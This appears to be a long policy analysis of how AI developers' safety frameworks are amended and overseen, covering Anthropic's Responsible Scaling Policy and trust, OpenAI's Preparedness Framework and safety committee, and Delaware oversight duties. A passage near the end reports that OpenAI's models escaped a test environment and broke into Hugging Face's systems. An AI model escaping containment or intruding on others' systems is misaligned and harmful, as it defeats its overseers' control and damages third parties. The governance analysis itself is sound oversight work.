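Stock exchanges also restrict who may waive a company's code of conduct. Nasdaq's Rule 5610 (Federal Register, 2023) requires every listed company to have a code for all its directors, officers and employees, and only the board or a board committee may waive it for a director or executive officer. Until 2023, Nasdaq required the full board to approve such waivers. The change brought its rule into line with the New York Stock Exchange's, according to JD Supra's *Recent Updates to Nasdaq Listing Rules*. Nasdaq's rules now apply to Anthropic, whose shares began trading there on November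 19, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, was already listed there.

The exchanges don't say who must approve an amendment to the code. Usually the board does, and the announcement can give little detail. In September 2025 the railcar maker Trinity Industries posted a *Notice of Amendment* (2025) reporting that its board had approved changes to its code. These "include, but are not limited to", edits to the wording, better image quality, updated links, and a quote from a current employee in place of one from a former employee. The changes were probably minor, but the notice alone doesn't rule out a more important one. Anthropic's marked-up comparisons of its safety policy are much more useful.

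Waivers of ethics codes seem to be uncommon. Compliance Week's *Ethics waivers rare most posted on corporate web sites*, an early report on the SEC's rules, found few, mostly posted on company websites, which makes them hard to count. Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, in *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8‐K*, examined all the Item 5.05 filings from 2004 to 2020, but those filings wouldn't include waivers disclosed only on a company's website.

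A low count of disclosed waivers doesn't prove that officers follow the rules, either. A code might forbid officers to do business with the company "unless the audit committee approves". A deal the committee approves then complies with the code, so the company has no waiver to disclose. The adjustment clauses in safety frameworks work in a similar way.

### Where safety frameworks fall

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks near the bottom, with ordinary internal policies, because the CEO can almost certainly amend it. Google's framework is hard to place because the company doesn't say who decides.

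Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is about as hard to change as a code of ethics. It requires board approval and prompt publication of amendments, which is stricter than the legal minimum for a code. Its rules on waivers are much weaker. Anthropic can take months to report a departure from the protections in a Risk Report, while a public company must disclose a chief executive's waiver from its code of ethics within four business days. OpenAI's CEO can accept the remaining risk of a release without the board's prior approval, but chief executives of Nasdaq companies can't exempt themselves from even a rule about gifts.

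The documents also differ in where their amendment rules come from. Anthropic's board can't abolish the SEC's four-day deadline. But the requirement that the board approve changes to the safety policy is part of that policy, so the board could remove it by the same vote as any other change. The policy also has no equivalent of Delaware's protection for supermajority clauses, so the board could also weaken or remove the trustees' veto over certain Risk Reports.

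### The same sentence in five documents

Suppose a listed Delaware company promises, "We will not deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y," and management later wants to delete the sentence. The table shows what the company would have to do, depending on which document contains the promise. The last column covers breaches while the promise is still in force, because deleting it properly usually leaves little to sue over.

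| Document | Who must agree to delete it | How long it takes | Who learns of the deletion | Who could sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and holders of a majority of the voting stock, or more if the charter requires it | Usually weeks or months | Stockholders before the vote, and the public | Stockholders |
| Contract | The company and the other party | An afternoon, or never if the other party refuses | Possibly only the parties | The other party |
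| Bylaw | Usually the board alone, or the stockholders alone | One board meeting, or a stockholder vote | The public, generally within four business days | Stockholders |
| Code of ethics | Usually the board | One board meeting | The public within four business days, if the SEC's rule covers the sentence | Probably nobody for the breach alone; the SEC for a missing disclosure |
| Safety framework | Anthropic: the board, after consulting the trustees. OpenAI: the CEO | One board meeting, or a day | Anthropic: the public, by the effective date. OpenAI: no stated deadline in the Preparedness Framework | Probably nobody for the breach alone, unless a law requires compliance |

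The contract could be the strongest or the weakest of the five, depending on the other party. A customer or investor might want the model released as much as the company does, and would then readily agree to waive the promise. Members of the public who feared the model generally couldn't object, because they aren't parties to the contract. The promise would work best if the other party had its own reasons to insist on it, as an insurer might.

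A court might strike down the bylaw version. It requires a particular business decision, and after the CA case a court could well find that it stops directors from using their judgment. A bylaw requiring a full board vote before any such deployment would be easier to defend in court, but it would commit the company to less.

If a company puts a promise about deploying models in its code of ethics, it may be able to delete the promise without filing anything. The SEC's disclosure rule covers only provisions that apply to the specified officers and relate to one of the purposes in its definition, such as honesty or obedience to the law, and a promise about deployment may relate to none of them. The promise would fit better if it forbade any officer to authorize the deployment. Letting the CEO authorize it anyway would then look like a waiver for an executive, which the exchange allows only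 the board or a committee to grant.

A stockholder or customer would struggle to bring a claim simply because a company broke its own voluntary safety framework. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks the framework it publishes under state law, but this covers only commitments in that document.

The charter gives the sentence the most protection. Delaware lets a charter limit the powers of the company and its directors, and any stockholder could ask the state's Court of Chancery to enforce that limit. The difficulty is choosing who determines whether a model has passed threshold X. A charter may refer to facts outside its text, including a determination by "any person or body, including the corporation", if it explains clearly how those facts apply. If the charter let the company decide whether a model had passed the threshold, management could avoid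 a stockholder vote by finding that the model fell just short. If it named an outside evaluator instead, the company would need that evaluator's finding or a charter amendment.

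## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on amendments

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to advise on amendments is a weak check by itself. But the trustees also elect most of Anthropic's board, so they could remove directors who ignored their advice. How strong a check this is depends on how fast the trustees could act and who could take that power away from them.

### The trustees and the directors they elect

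Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T, whose only real use is to elect directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the company's final prospectus, reports that the trustees have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

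The Trust has seats for five trustees, and four were filled in late 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists advising the US government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

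The trustees elect their fellow trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and a trustee can serve any number of them. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has lost the others' confidence, whether for being too soft or too hard on the company. There has been some turnover. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced, isn't on Lichtenberg's list of trustees.

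Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That criticism is fair, though it matters less for amendments than for some other decisions. Noticing that a company is weakening a promise takes independence and experience of institutions at least as much as technical knowledge. However, these trustees would need help to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

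The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, as of early October, the trustees had filled only three of their four seats on the board. Their directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO; Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi.

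If the trustees are slow to fill a vacancy like that, they lose their majority among the directors in office. In the prospectus, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which means seats, whether or not they are filled. With one of the Trust's seats empty, the six remaining directors could split three against three, and under the charter then in force the CEO could break a tie. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats also requires an additional approval, so the trustees can't count on filling it alone.

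### What the trustees can do under the RSP

Accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

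The trustees' only veto is over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with other developers. In these comparisons, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, a model's marginal risk is low if it adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve all other reports themselves and then tell the board and the trustees.

In version 3.2 of the policy, dated April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees a larger role in examining these reports:

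- They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, or of sections of one.
- They must approve the outside reviewers whom Anthropic selects.
- They receive regular briefings on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

The board advises on the choice of reviewers and the trustees decide, which is the reverse of the rule for amendments. This power is useful because a company that picks its own reviewers will be tempted to pick lenient ones. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must not disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

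A review that the trustees request can be "public or private", and Anthropic doesn't say who chooses. If it is private, outsiders may never learn that the trustees were worried enough to ask for it.

The trustees have another way to force a review in some cases. The RSP requires a review when a report on a model past the research threshold is significantly redacted. A report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT judges that it is, so the trustees' judgment is enough even if the other three disagree.

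Besides the briefings, the trustees receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap and each Risk Report, which is sent promptly after the CEO and RSO approve it, along with staff criticisms of the draft. This should keep them fairly well informed about the models, but less so about how well the company follows its own rules. Anthropic updates the board every quarter on staff reports of possible breaches of the RSP and must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic has no stated duty to tell the trustees about either. They could therefore advise on whether to relax a rule without knowing that staff had been reporting breaches of it.

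The trustees' new powers do not cover amendments either. The trustees can ask an outside expert to examine a Risk Report, but they have no such right for a proposed change to the policy.

Like the veto, all of these rights come from the RSP, so the board can delete them. The right to elect directors is much safer because it rests on Anthropic's charter and the Trust's own agreement, which the board can't rewrite by itself.

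### Who can override the Trust

Anthropic has had five classes of shares since it went public in November. Only Class A and Class N carry a claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
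| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the three directors the Trust doesn't elect |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing the Trust's four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, keeps these voting terms. It only moves the creation of Class E from the completion of the share sale to just before completion.

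Lichtenberg explains that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share ceases to exist once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees' power could well outlast the founders'.

In the meantime, the founders can't use their 50.1% alone to abolish the Trust, because the board would have to start the charter amendment and the Trust would get a separate class vote. loops found that the charter in force before the share sale went further, requiring the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders to convert the Trust's shares into ordinary ones. No other provision of that charter let shareholders override the Trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in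 the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Under the Trust's original design, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described it in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. This made some sense for an experiment that might go wrong, but it also left the Trust open to the commercial pressure it was meant to resist. In June 2026, before the share sale, Fortune (2026) still described investors as having a "kill switch".

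Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as giving the founders and employees, acting together, the power to overrule the Trust. The prospectus cover is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it. The Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, which implies exceptions, and the cover doesn't list the limited matters on which employees vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as voting on specified protections. Overruling the Trust would fit either description. Mowshowitz is probably right, but much depends on how large a majority of employees the founders would need, and the summary of the S-1 in his post gives no figure.

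If this reading is correct, the power to override the Trust has moved from investors to people inside the company. That helps protect against one danger, pressure from shareholders. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. But Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, hold shares with no general vote, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

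For amendments to the RSP, though, the people most likely to clash with the trustees are the company's managers. The CEO is also one of the founders who could try to overrule the Trust, in which case employees would be the main protection. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, so the vote stays with people who still work at Anthropic. Many of them presumably care about safety, but many also own ordinary shares whose value could depend on the release in question.

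The best-known criticism of the Trust came before any of this. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) objected that Anthropic had not published the details, that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

Critics were right to complain about secrecy, and Anthropic has now largely addressed this by filing the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to the S-1. Their other criticisms still have merit. There is no publicly known case of the trustees making Anthropic do something its founders opposed. An academic paper covered by Fortune rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's, but acknowledged that it hadn't resolved the underlying tension between mission and profit. That seems about right. The trust's power over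 four directors is uncertain, but the trust is still a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which elects no directors.

### What the trustees could do if the board deleted their veto

Suppose Anthropic has a model so capable that the company can justify releasing it only by arguing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous. The CEO and RSO send the Risk Report to the board and the trustees. The board approves it but the trustees refuse, so the RSP bars Anthropic from releasing the model.

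Suppose that on Tuesday the CEO and RSO propose an amendment that removes the requirement for the trustees' approval. The board consults the trustees on a call that afternoon and passes the amendment over their objection. On Wednesday morning Anthropic posts the new version, which takes effect the same day, and the CEO and RSO approve the Risk Report by themselves. The trustees' veto has lasted two days, and Anthropic has complied with the text of its policy at every step.

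There is no sign that Anthropic plans anything like this. But a veto is meant for times when people badly want to go ahead, so what the trustees could do about it still matters.

The trustees' best chance to stop the amendment is to call the four directors they elected before the board votes on Tuesday and ask them to oppose it. If all four do, it fails by four votes to three. If one of them sides with the other three directors, it passes by the same margin. The trustees can't give orders, since the directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgment. If one of the Trust's four seats is empty, the vote is tied even if the remaining three all oppose the amendment, and the CEO would win the tie if the new charter keeps the old tie-breaking rule.

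The trustees could also remove a director who wouldn't listen to them. If they decide this by majority, as they do when they appoint trustees, three of the current four would have to agree. The formalities might then take only hours, because the Trust holds all the Class T stock and Delaware law generally lets stockholders act by written consent unless the charter forbids it. But removing the director without a replacement would only turn a four-to-three defeat into a tie. The trustees would need a new director ready to start, and finding one for a company of this size usually takes weeks or months.

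A slower response could still matter. Once the trustees had a sympathetic majority on the board, that majority could order management to withdraw the model without relying on a rule in the RSP. Restoring the deleted rule would be harder because the policy provides for changes proposed by the CEO and RSO. The new board would have to instruct the CEO to propose it, or find a CEO who would. If the founders expected this, they could try to overrule the Trust with the employees' help, though a vote of the whole staff would presumably take longer than a board meeting.

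An outside review would come too late, because Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days and doesn't have to hold a release while they work. The board could also delete the trustees' right to request a review in the same amendment that removed their veto.

Going public would be faster. A trustee could resign and explain why, and a letter from a former chairman of the Federal Reserve would get attention. How much trustees could reveal would depend on their duties of confidentiality. In the RSP, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, job candidates and former employees from raising safety concerns, but the promise doesn't mention trustees.

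The veto is valuable mostly because such a confrontation is possible. The deletion would appear in the public change log within hours, and the directors who voted for it would depend on the trustees for their seats. A rule requiring the trustees' consent to changes in their own powers would still be a much more dependable protection.

Management would probably choose a less visible route that requires no amendment. Since the RSO interprets the policy, the CEO and RSO could decide that the comparison with rivals played a supporting role and not a "major role", approve the report themselves and inform the trustees afterwards. The trustees would still see the full report and the staff's criticisms of it, so they could dispute that interpretation, but the policy doesn't specify who would settle the dispute.

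### The February 2026 rewrite

The Trust's largest test so far came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy. TIME reported that the board voted unanimously.

Little else about the decision is public. Anthropic's change log covers version 3.0 in two sentences, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a summary. Neither sentence mentions the vote or the trustees. Outsiders don't know what the trustees advised, whether they agreed with one another, how long they had to read the draft, or whether the board changed anything in response. This information matters because the amendment replaced the commitments for which the policy was best known.

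A unanimous vote means every director the Trust had elected supported the rewrite. One was Hastings, who joined the board in 2025 and still held a Trust seat in October 2026, so the trustees evidently didn't consider his vote a reason to remove him. The most likely explanation is that most of the trustees agreed with the rewrite or could at least accept it. But the public record would be the same if they had objected and decided that a fight over directors wasn't worth it.

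Directors chosen by the trustees may not have been a majority of the board when it voted. The Trust gained its right to four seats only in the month of the vote, and Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, seven weeks after the vote.

The trustees did gain from the rewrite. Their veto over Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk seems to have arrived with version 3.0, since it doesn't appear as an addition in any later change log entry. Anthropic added the briefings and the powers over outside review nine weeks later. It hasn't given a reason for these additions. The trustees might have asked for them in return for their support, or management might have offered them because the new policy relies so much more on judgment.

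Bernanke and Stubbs both joined the Trust after the rewrite, so if the board proposed another now, half of the trustees it had to consult would be new to the process.

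## Board adoption and directors' legal duties

When Anthropic's board approves a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, it creates a record that the directors know about a catastrophic risk and have chosen a way to manage it. If the directors later ignored that risk, stockholders could use the record against them. If management had adopted the policy alone, the directors could more easily say they had never considered the risk. Board approval does not give anyone outside the company a right to enforce the policy.

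Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act honestly in its interests. The company's charter can protect them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Lawsuits over a board's failure to monitor a danger therefore usually rely on the duty of oversight, which is part of the duty of loyalty.

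### The duty of oversight

The duty dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders blamed the directors for not noticing the problem. The judge approved a settlement that required no payment from the directors, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that information about such problems reaches it. He also wrote that a claim for breach of this duty is possibly the hardest kind to win in corporate law.

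The Delaware Supreme Court adopted directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). According to Matera (2026), directors can breach it by failing to set up a reasonable system for reporting risks to them, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it or respond to its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Either breach requires bad faith, meaning a sustained failure to exercise oversight or a conscious disregard of a known risk. The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million in penalties for not reporting suspicious transactions, but it had a reporting system.

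For years, Delaware courts dismissed almost every claim that directors had failed to oversee their company's risks. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important risk, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular process for discussing it. Managers had received reports of contamination that never reached the board. After *Marchand*, a company with a "mission-critical" risk needs a system for reporting that risk to its directors.

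The Boeing case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The court found that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety, and that it disregarded the warning when the first plane crashed. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

In the McDonald's case (2023), which concerned the company's head of human resources, the court recognized that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. At an AI developer, this duty could apply to the CEO, the head of security or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The duty matters more at OpenAI, where the CEO can amend the Preparedness Framework without a board vote.

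### Why these suits usually fail

Stockholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Before they can question anyone under oath, they generally have to show, with specific facts, that the directors can't fairly decide whether the company should sue. Their best source for those facts is often the board's own minutes. Blue Bell's directors were vulnerable to such a claim largely because their minutes showed so little discussion of food safety.

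Stockholders who bring this claim must also show more than a bad outcome. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' networks, including those of US federal agencies, stockholders accused the company's board of neglecting cybersecurity. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) reports that the Delaware courts dismissed the case because the complaint lacked specific facts showing bad faith. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk unless the directors ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law.

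Trials are even rarer. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers as perhaps the first oversight case involving a public company director to reach trial. The trial began in July 2025, nearly thirty years after Caremark, and the parties settled on the second day.

According to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, no Delaware court had issued a final decision applying the duty to failures of AI governance by June 2026. A suit in federal court in California now accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI, but the complaint concerns copyright, biometric data and misleading the public, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, so the court's ruling might offer little guidance on catastrophic risk.

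### How adoption could put directors at risk

The argument that a board takes a legal risk by weakening or ignoring a framework it has adopted goes roughly like this:

1. Catastrophic harm from its models is a mission-critical risk for a frontier AI developer.
2. The directors must therefore have a system that brings this risk to them.
3. By adopting the framework, they acknowledged the risk and chose the framework as at least part of that system.
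4. A report that a model has crossed a threshold without the required safeguards is therefore a red flag.
5. Directors who ignore the report, or who remove the rule that produced it, are knowingly failing to do their job.
6. If the company then suffers a large loss, its stockholders can sue the directors for it.

The first premise is plausible but untested. Stanford Law School makes a similar case about AI systems that improve themselves, and concedes that no court has accepted it. *Marchand* concerned an immediate physical danger in a heavily regulated industry, and Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks the same way. Much of the other recent writing is about companies that use AI rather than build it. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty applies once a company manages its material risks through AI. *Law at the Speed of AI*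 (2026) suggests that boards of companies run largely by AI agents may be in a position similar to that of Blue Bell's board. The argument for a duty is considerably easier to make when a developer's own policy describes its product as potentially catastrophic.

Board adoption helps most with the third premise. Stanford Law School advises company lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, because courts are more forgiving when directors neglect a business risk. A framework with thresholds and required safeguards already presents it that way. A board that declined to adopt one to avoid stricter treatment by the courts, and had no other system, would be closer to Blue Bell's.

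The law mostly distinguishes between ignoring a rule and amending it, whereas the fifth premise treats them as equivalent. If staff tell Anthropic's directors that a model lacks a required safeguard and the directors do nothing, their inaction looks like conscious disregard of a red flag. If they instead commission advice, debate it and vote to relax the rule, they have done much of what the duty of oversight requires.

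The sixth premise limits the argument to cases where something has gone badly wrong, because a reckless amendment may cause the company no loss if no accident follows. Even after an accident, outsiders who were hurt can't sue the directors for breaching this duty, because the directors owe it to the company.

### A reasoned amendment is hard to challenge

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a stockholder rebuts that presumption, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise. The rule would almost certainly protect a board that amended the safety policy with the support of a staff memo, outside advice and an hour of recorded discussion, even if the amendment removed the policy's most important safeguard.

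Recent scholarship mostly agrees. Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI does not raise the standard for oversight, and that courts look for a sustained, good-faith effort and don't judge the quality of the technology. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that boards' decisions about adopting AI are well protected from stockholder challenges in Australia and Ireland too.

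The duty of oversight therefore protects a framework's reporting provisions better than its safeguards. A board can probably lower a safeguard if it has reasons. Its legal position would be weaker if it deleted the provisions that keep it informed, such as the quarterly updates that Anthropic's directors receive on staff reports of possible breaches, without replacing them, because the directors would be removing the reporting system that the law requires them to have.

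Anthropic's directors have further protection because the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and that public purpose. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they are informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgment would approve the decision.

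Courts' deference to directors' decisions protects a board that keeps an expensive safeguard. In a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one reader argued that Anthropic's board could fire the CEO and win in court even if it openly expected a massive loss of shareholder value, as long as it had weighed shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. That is probably right, but the same deference protects a board that drops the safeguard. Its directors could say that a safety-minded company does more good at the frontier than after falling behind, and a judge would be very reluctant to disagree.

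The public can't enforce the balance either, because only stockholders can sue over it. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors in Anthropic own $2 million of stock, but few are likely to sue the company for releasing a profitable model too soon.

### When the policy becomes a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 considerably strengthens the case against a board that ignores its company's framework, because breaking a promise in a framework the law requires can also be illegal. Stanford Law School argues that at companies covered by the law, the board's duty rests on compliance with a statute and doesn't have to be inferred from the nature of the business.

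The statute also takes away the directors' best defense, which is that releasing a model without a promised safeguard was a business judgment. They can no longer say this if the promise is in the statutory framework and they know they are breaking it. Under Delaware law, a board may not choose to break the law because doing so is profitable. Robert Rhee, in another article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists knowing violation of law as a form of corporate bad faith separate from failure of oversight.

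The statute also creates evidence of what a company knew. Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Once a company has reported an incident, stockholders can ask what its directors did about it or, if the directors never heard of it, why the company's internal reporting system failed.

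But the statute does much less to stop a board from weakening its framework. A developer may change the document as long as it publishes the new version and its justification, so a board that deletes a promise before releasing the model has not broken that promise. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation are also small for companies of this size, so a stockholder would still need a larger loss to make a suit worthwhile.

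A developer can also leave its most demanding promises out of the document the statute requires. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, found that the company's promise to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities appears in its Preparedness Framework but not in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's directors would struggle to defend ignoring that promise, though probably not because of the statute.

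### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. The company also promised, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), an integrated safety and security framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee".

In 2024, OpenAI publicly described a committee that approves a safety framework. If it meant the Preparedness Framework, the rule that followed was weaker. Under the April 2025 text, the leadership decides and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". OpenAI may have meant a different document, but neither of its current frameworks gives the committee the role of approving amendments.

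In October 2025 OpenAI restructured. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring because the nonprofit holds charitable assets. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Both officials agreed not to object in return for commitments. California recorded its agreement in a signed memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025). Either side can take the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and it ends only if both agree.

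None of the terms mentions the Preparedness Framework or how to amend it. Several could still apply to a change in its text.

| Commitment | Would it apply to an amendment? |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission | Yes, if the directors make the decision. It doesn't mention the CEO acting as an officer |
| A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions | Probably, but the contract isn't public |
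| The SSC can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit it | No, but the committee can use this power whatever the text allows |
| California's attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | Only if the amendment changes the committee's powers |
| Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | Possibly, if the amendment changes who makes decisions |
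| The Foundation must consent in writing to six kinds of action, such as changing the mission | Not on its face |
| California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, such as a change of control | No |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) singled out the first commitment as the most important. That commitment removes the balancing that protects Anthropic's directors, so a director of OpenAI's corporation who voted to relax a safeguard to win customers would break the charter. This would be difficult to prove, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals. The commitment covers decisions by the board and the SSC, so it might not apply to an amendment that the CEO made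 alone.

The approval right could matter most for amendments. California's memorandum ties it to the "safety and security processes and practices" for developing and deploying models, and the Preparedness Framework seems a clear example of such a process. But the right is also meant to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, when the leadership made decisions and the board could reverse them. The contract might therefore require the committee's consent to an amendment before it takes effect, or only let the committee reverse it afterward. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and could check which it does.

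The committee's power to halt releases is a useful safeguard because the committee could still stop a dangerous model if the CEO raised a threshold so that the model no longer counted as High. This is better than Anthropic's arrangement, in which the trustees' veto depends on a text that the board can rewrite. OpenAI would also have to notify California's attorney general before materially reducing the committee's power, but there is no minimum notice period and the attorney general could not veto the change.

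### Whether the committee can use its powers

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back.

The committee is only partly independent. Kolter may not sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. That access is valuable because a board can oversee only what it hears about. Fortune reported that former OpenAI directors had testified that Sam Altman, the CEO, misled them. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's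 first year under the terms, Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't also sit on the corporation's board.

Christiano is unlikely to be lenient. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation.

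The central question in *Marchand*, whether warnings reached the board, arose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account is based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody had, stockholders could argue that OpenAI lacked an adequate reporting system, though they would still have to show bad faith. The directors certainly know now, so ignoring a similar warning would be riskier for them.

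OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework in response, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The version in force predates the restructuring, so it says that "the Board" can reverse the leadership's decisions without specifying which of the two boards. The rewrite could specify which board has that power and whether the committee must approve future amendments.

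## The same executives write, amend and apply the policy

After Anthropic missed a testing deadline in the RSP's first year, the next version of the policy allowed more time. Anthropic gave a sensible reason in its change log, which was that the shorter deadline had made teams test often when they could have been improving the tests. Still, the company's management was responsible for meeting the deadline, judged whether missing it mattered, and then asked the board for a longer one.

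Management was responsible here for writing the rules, judging whether a case fell under them, and proposing changes to them. A restaurant owner, by contrast, can't write the hygiene code, inspect her own kitchen and then relax the code after a bad result. A company with a voluntary policy will always have all three responsibilities, but it can give them to different people.

### Who holds the three roles

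| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI, under the Preparedness Framework |
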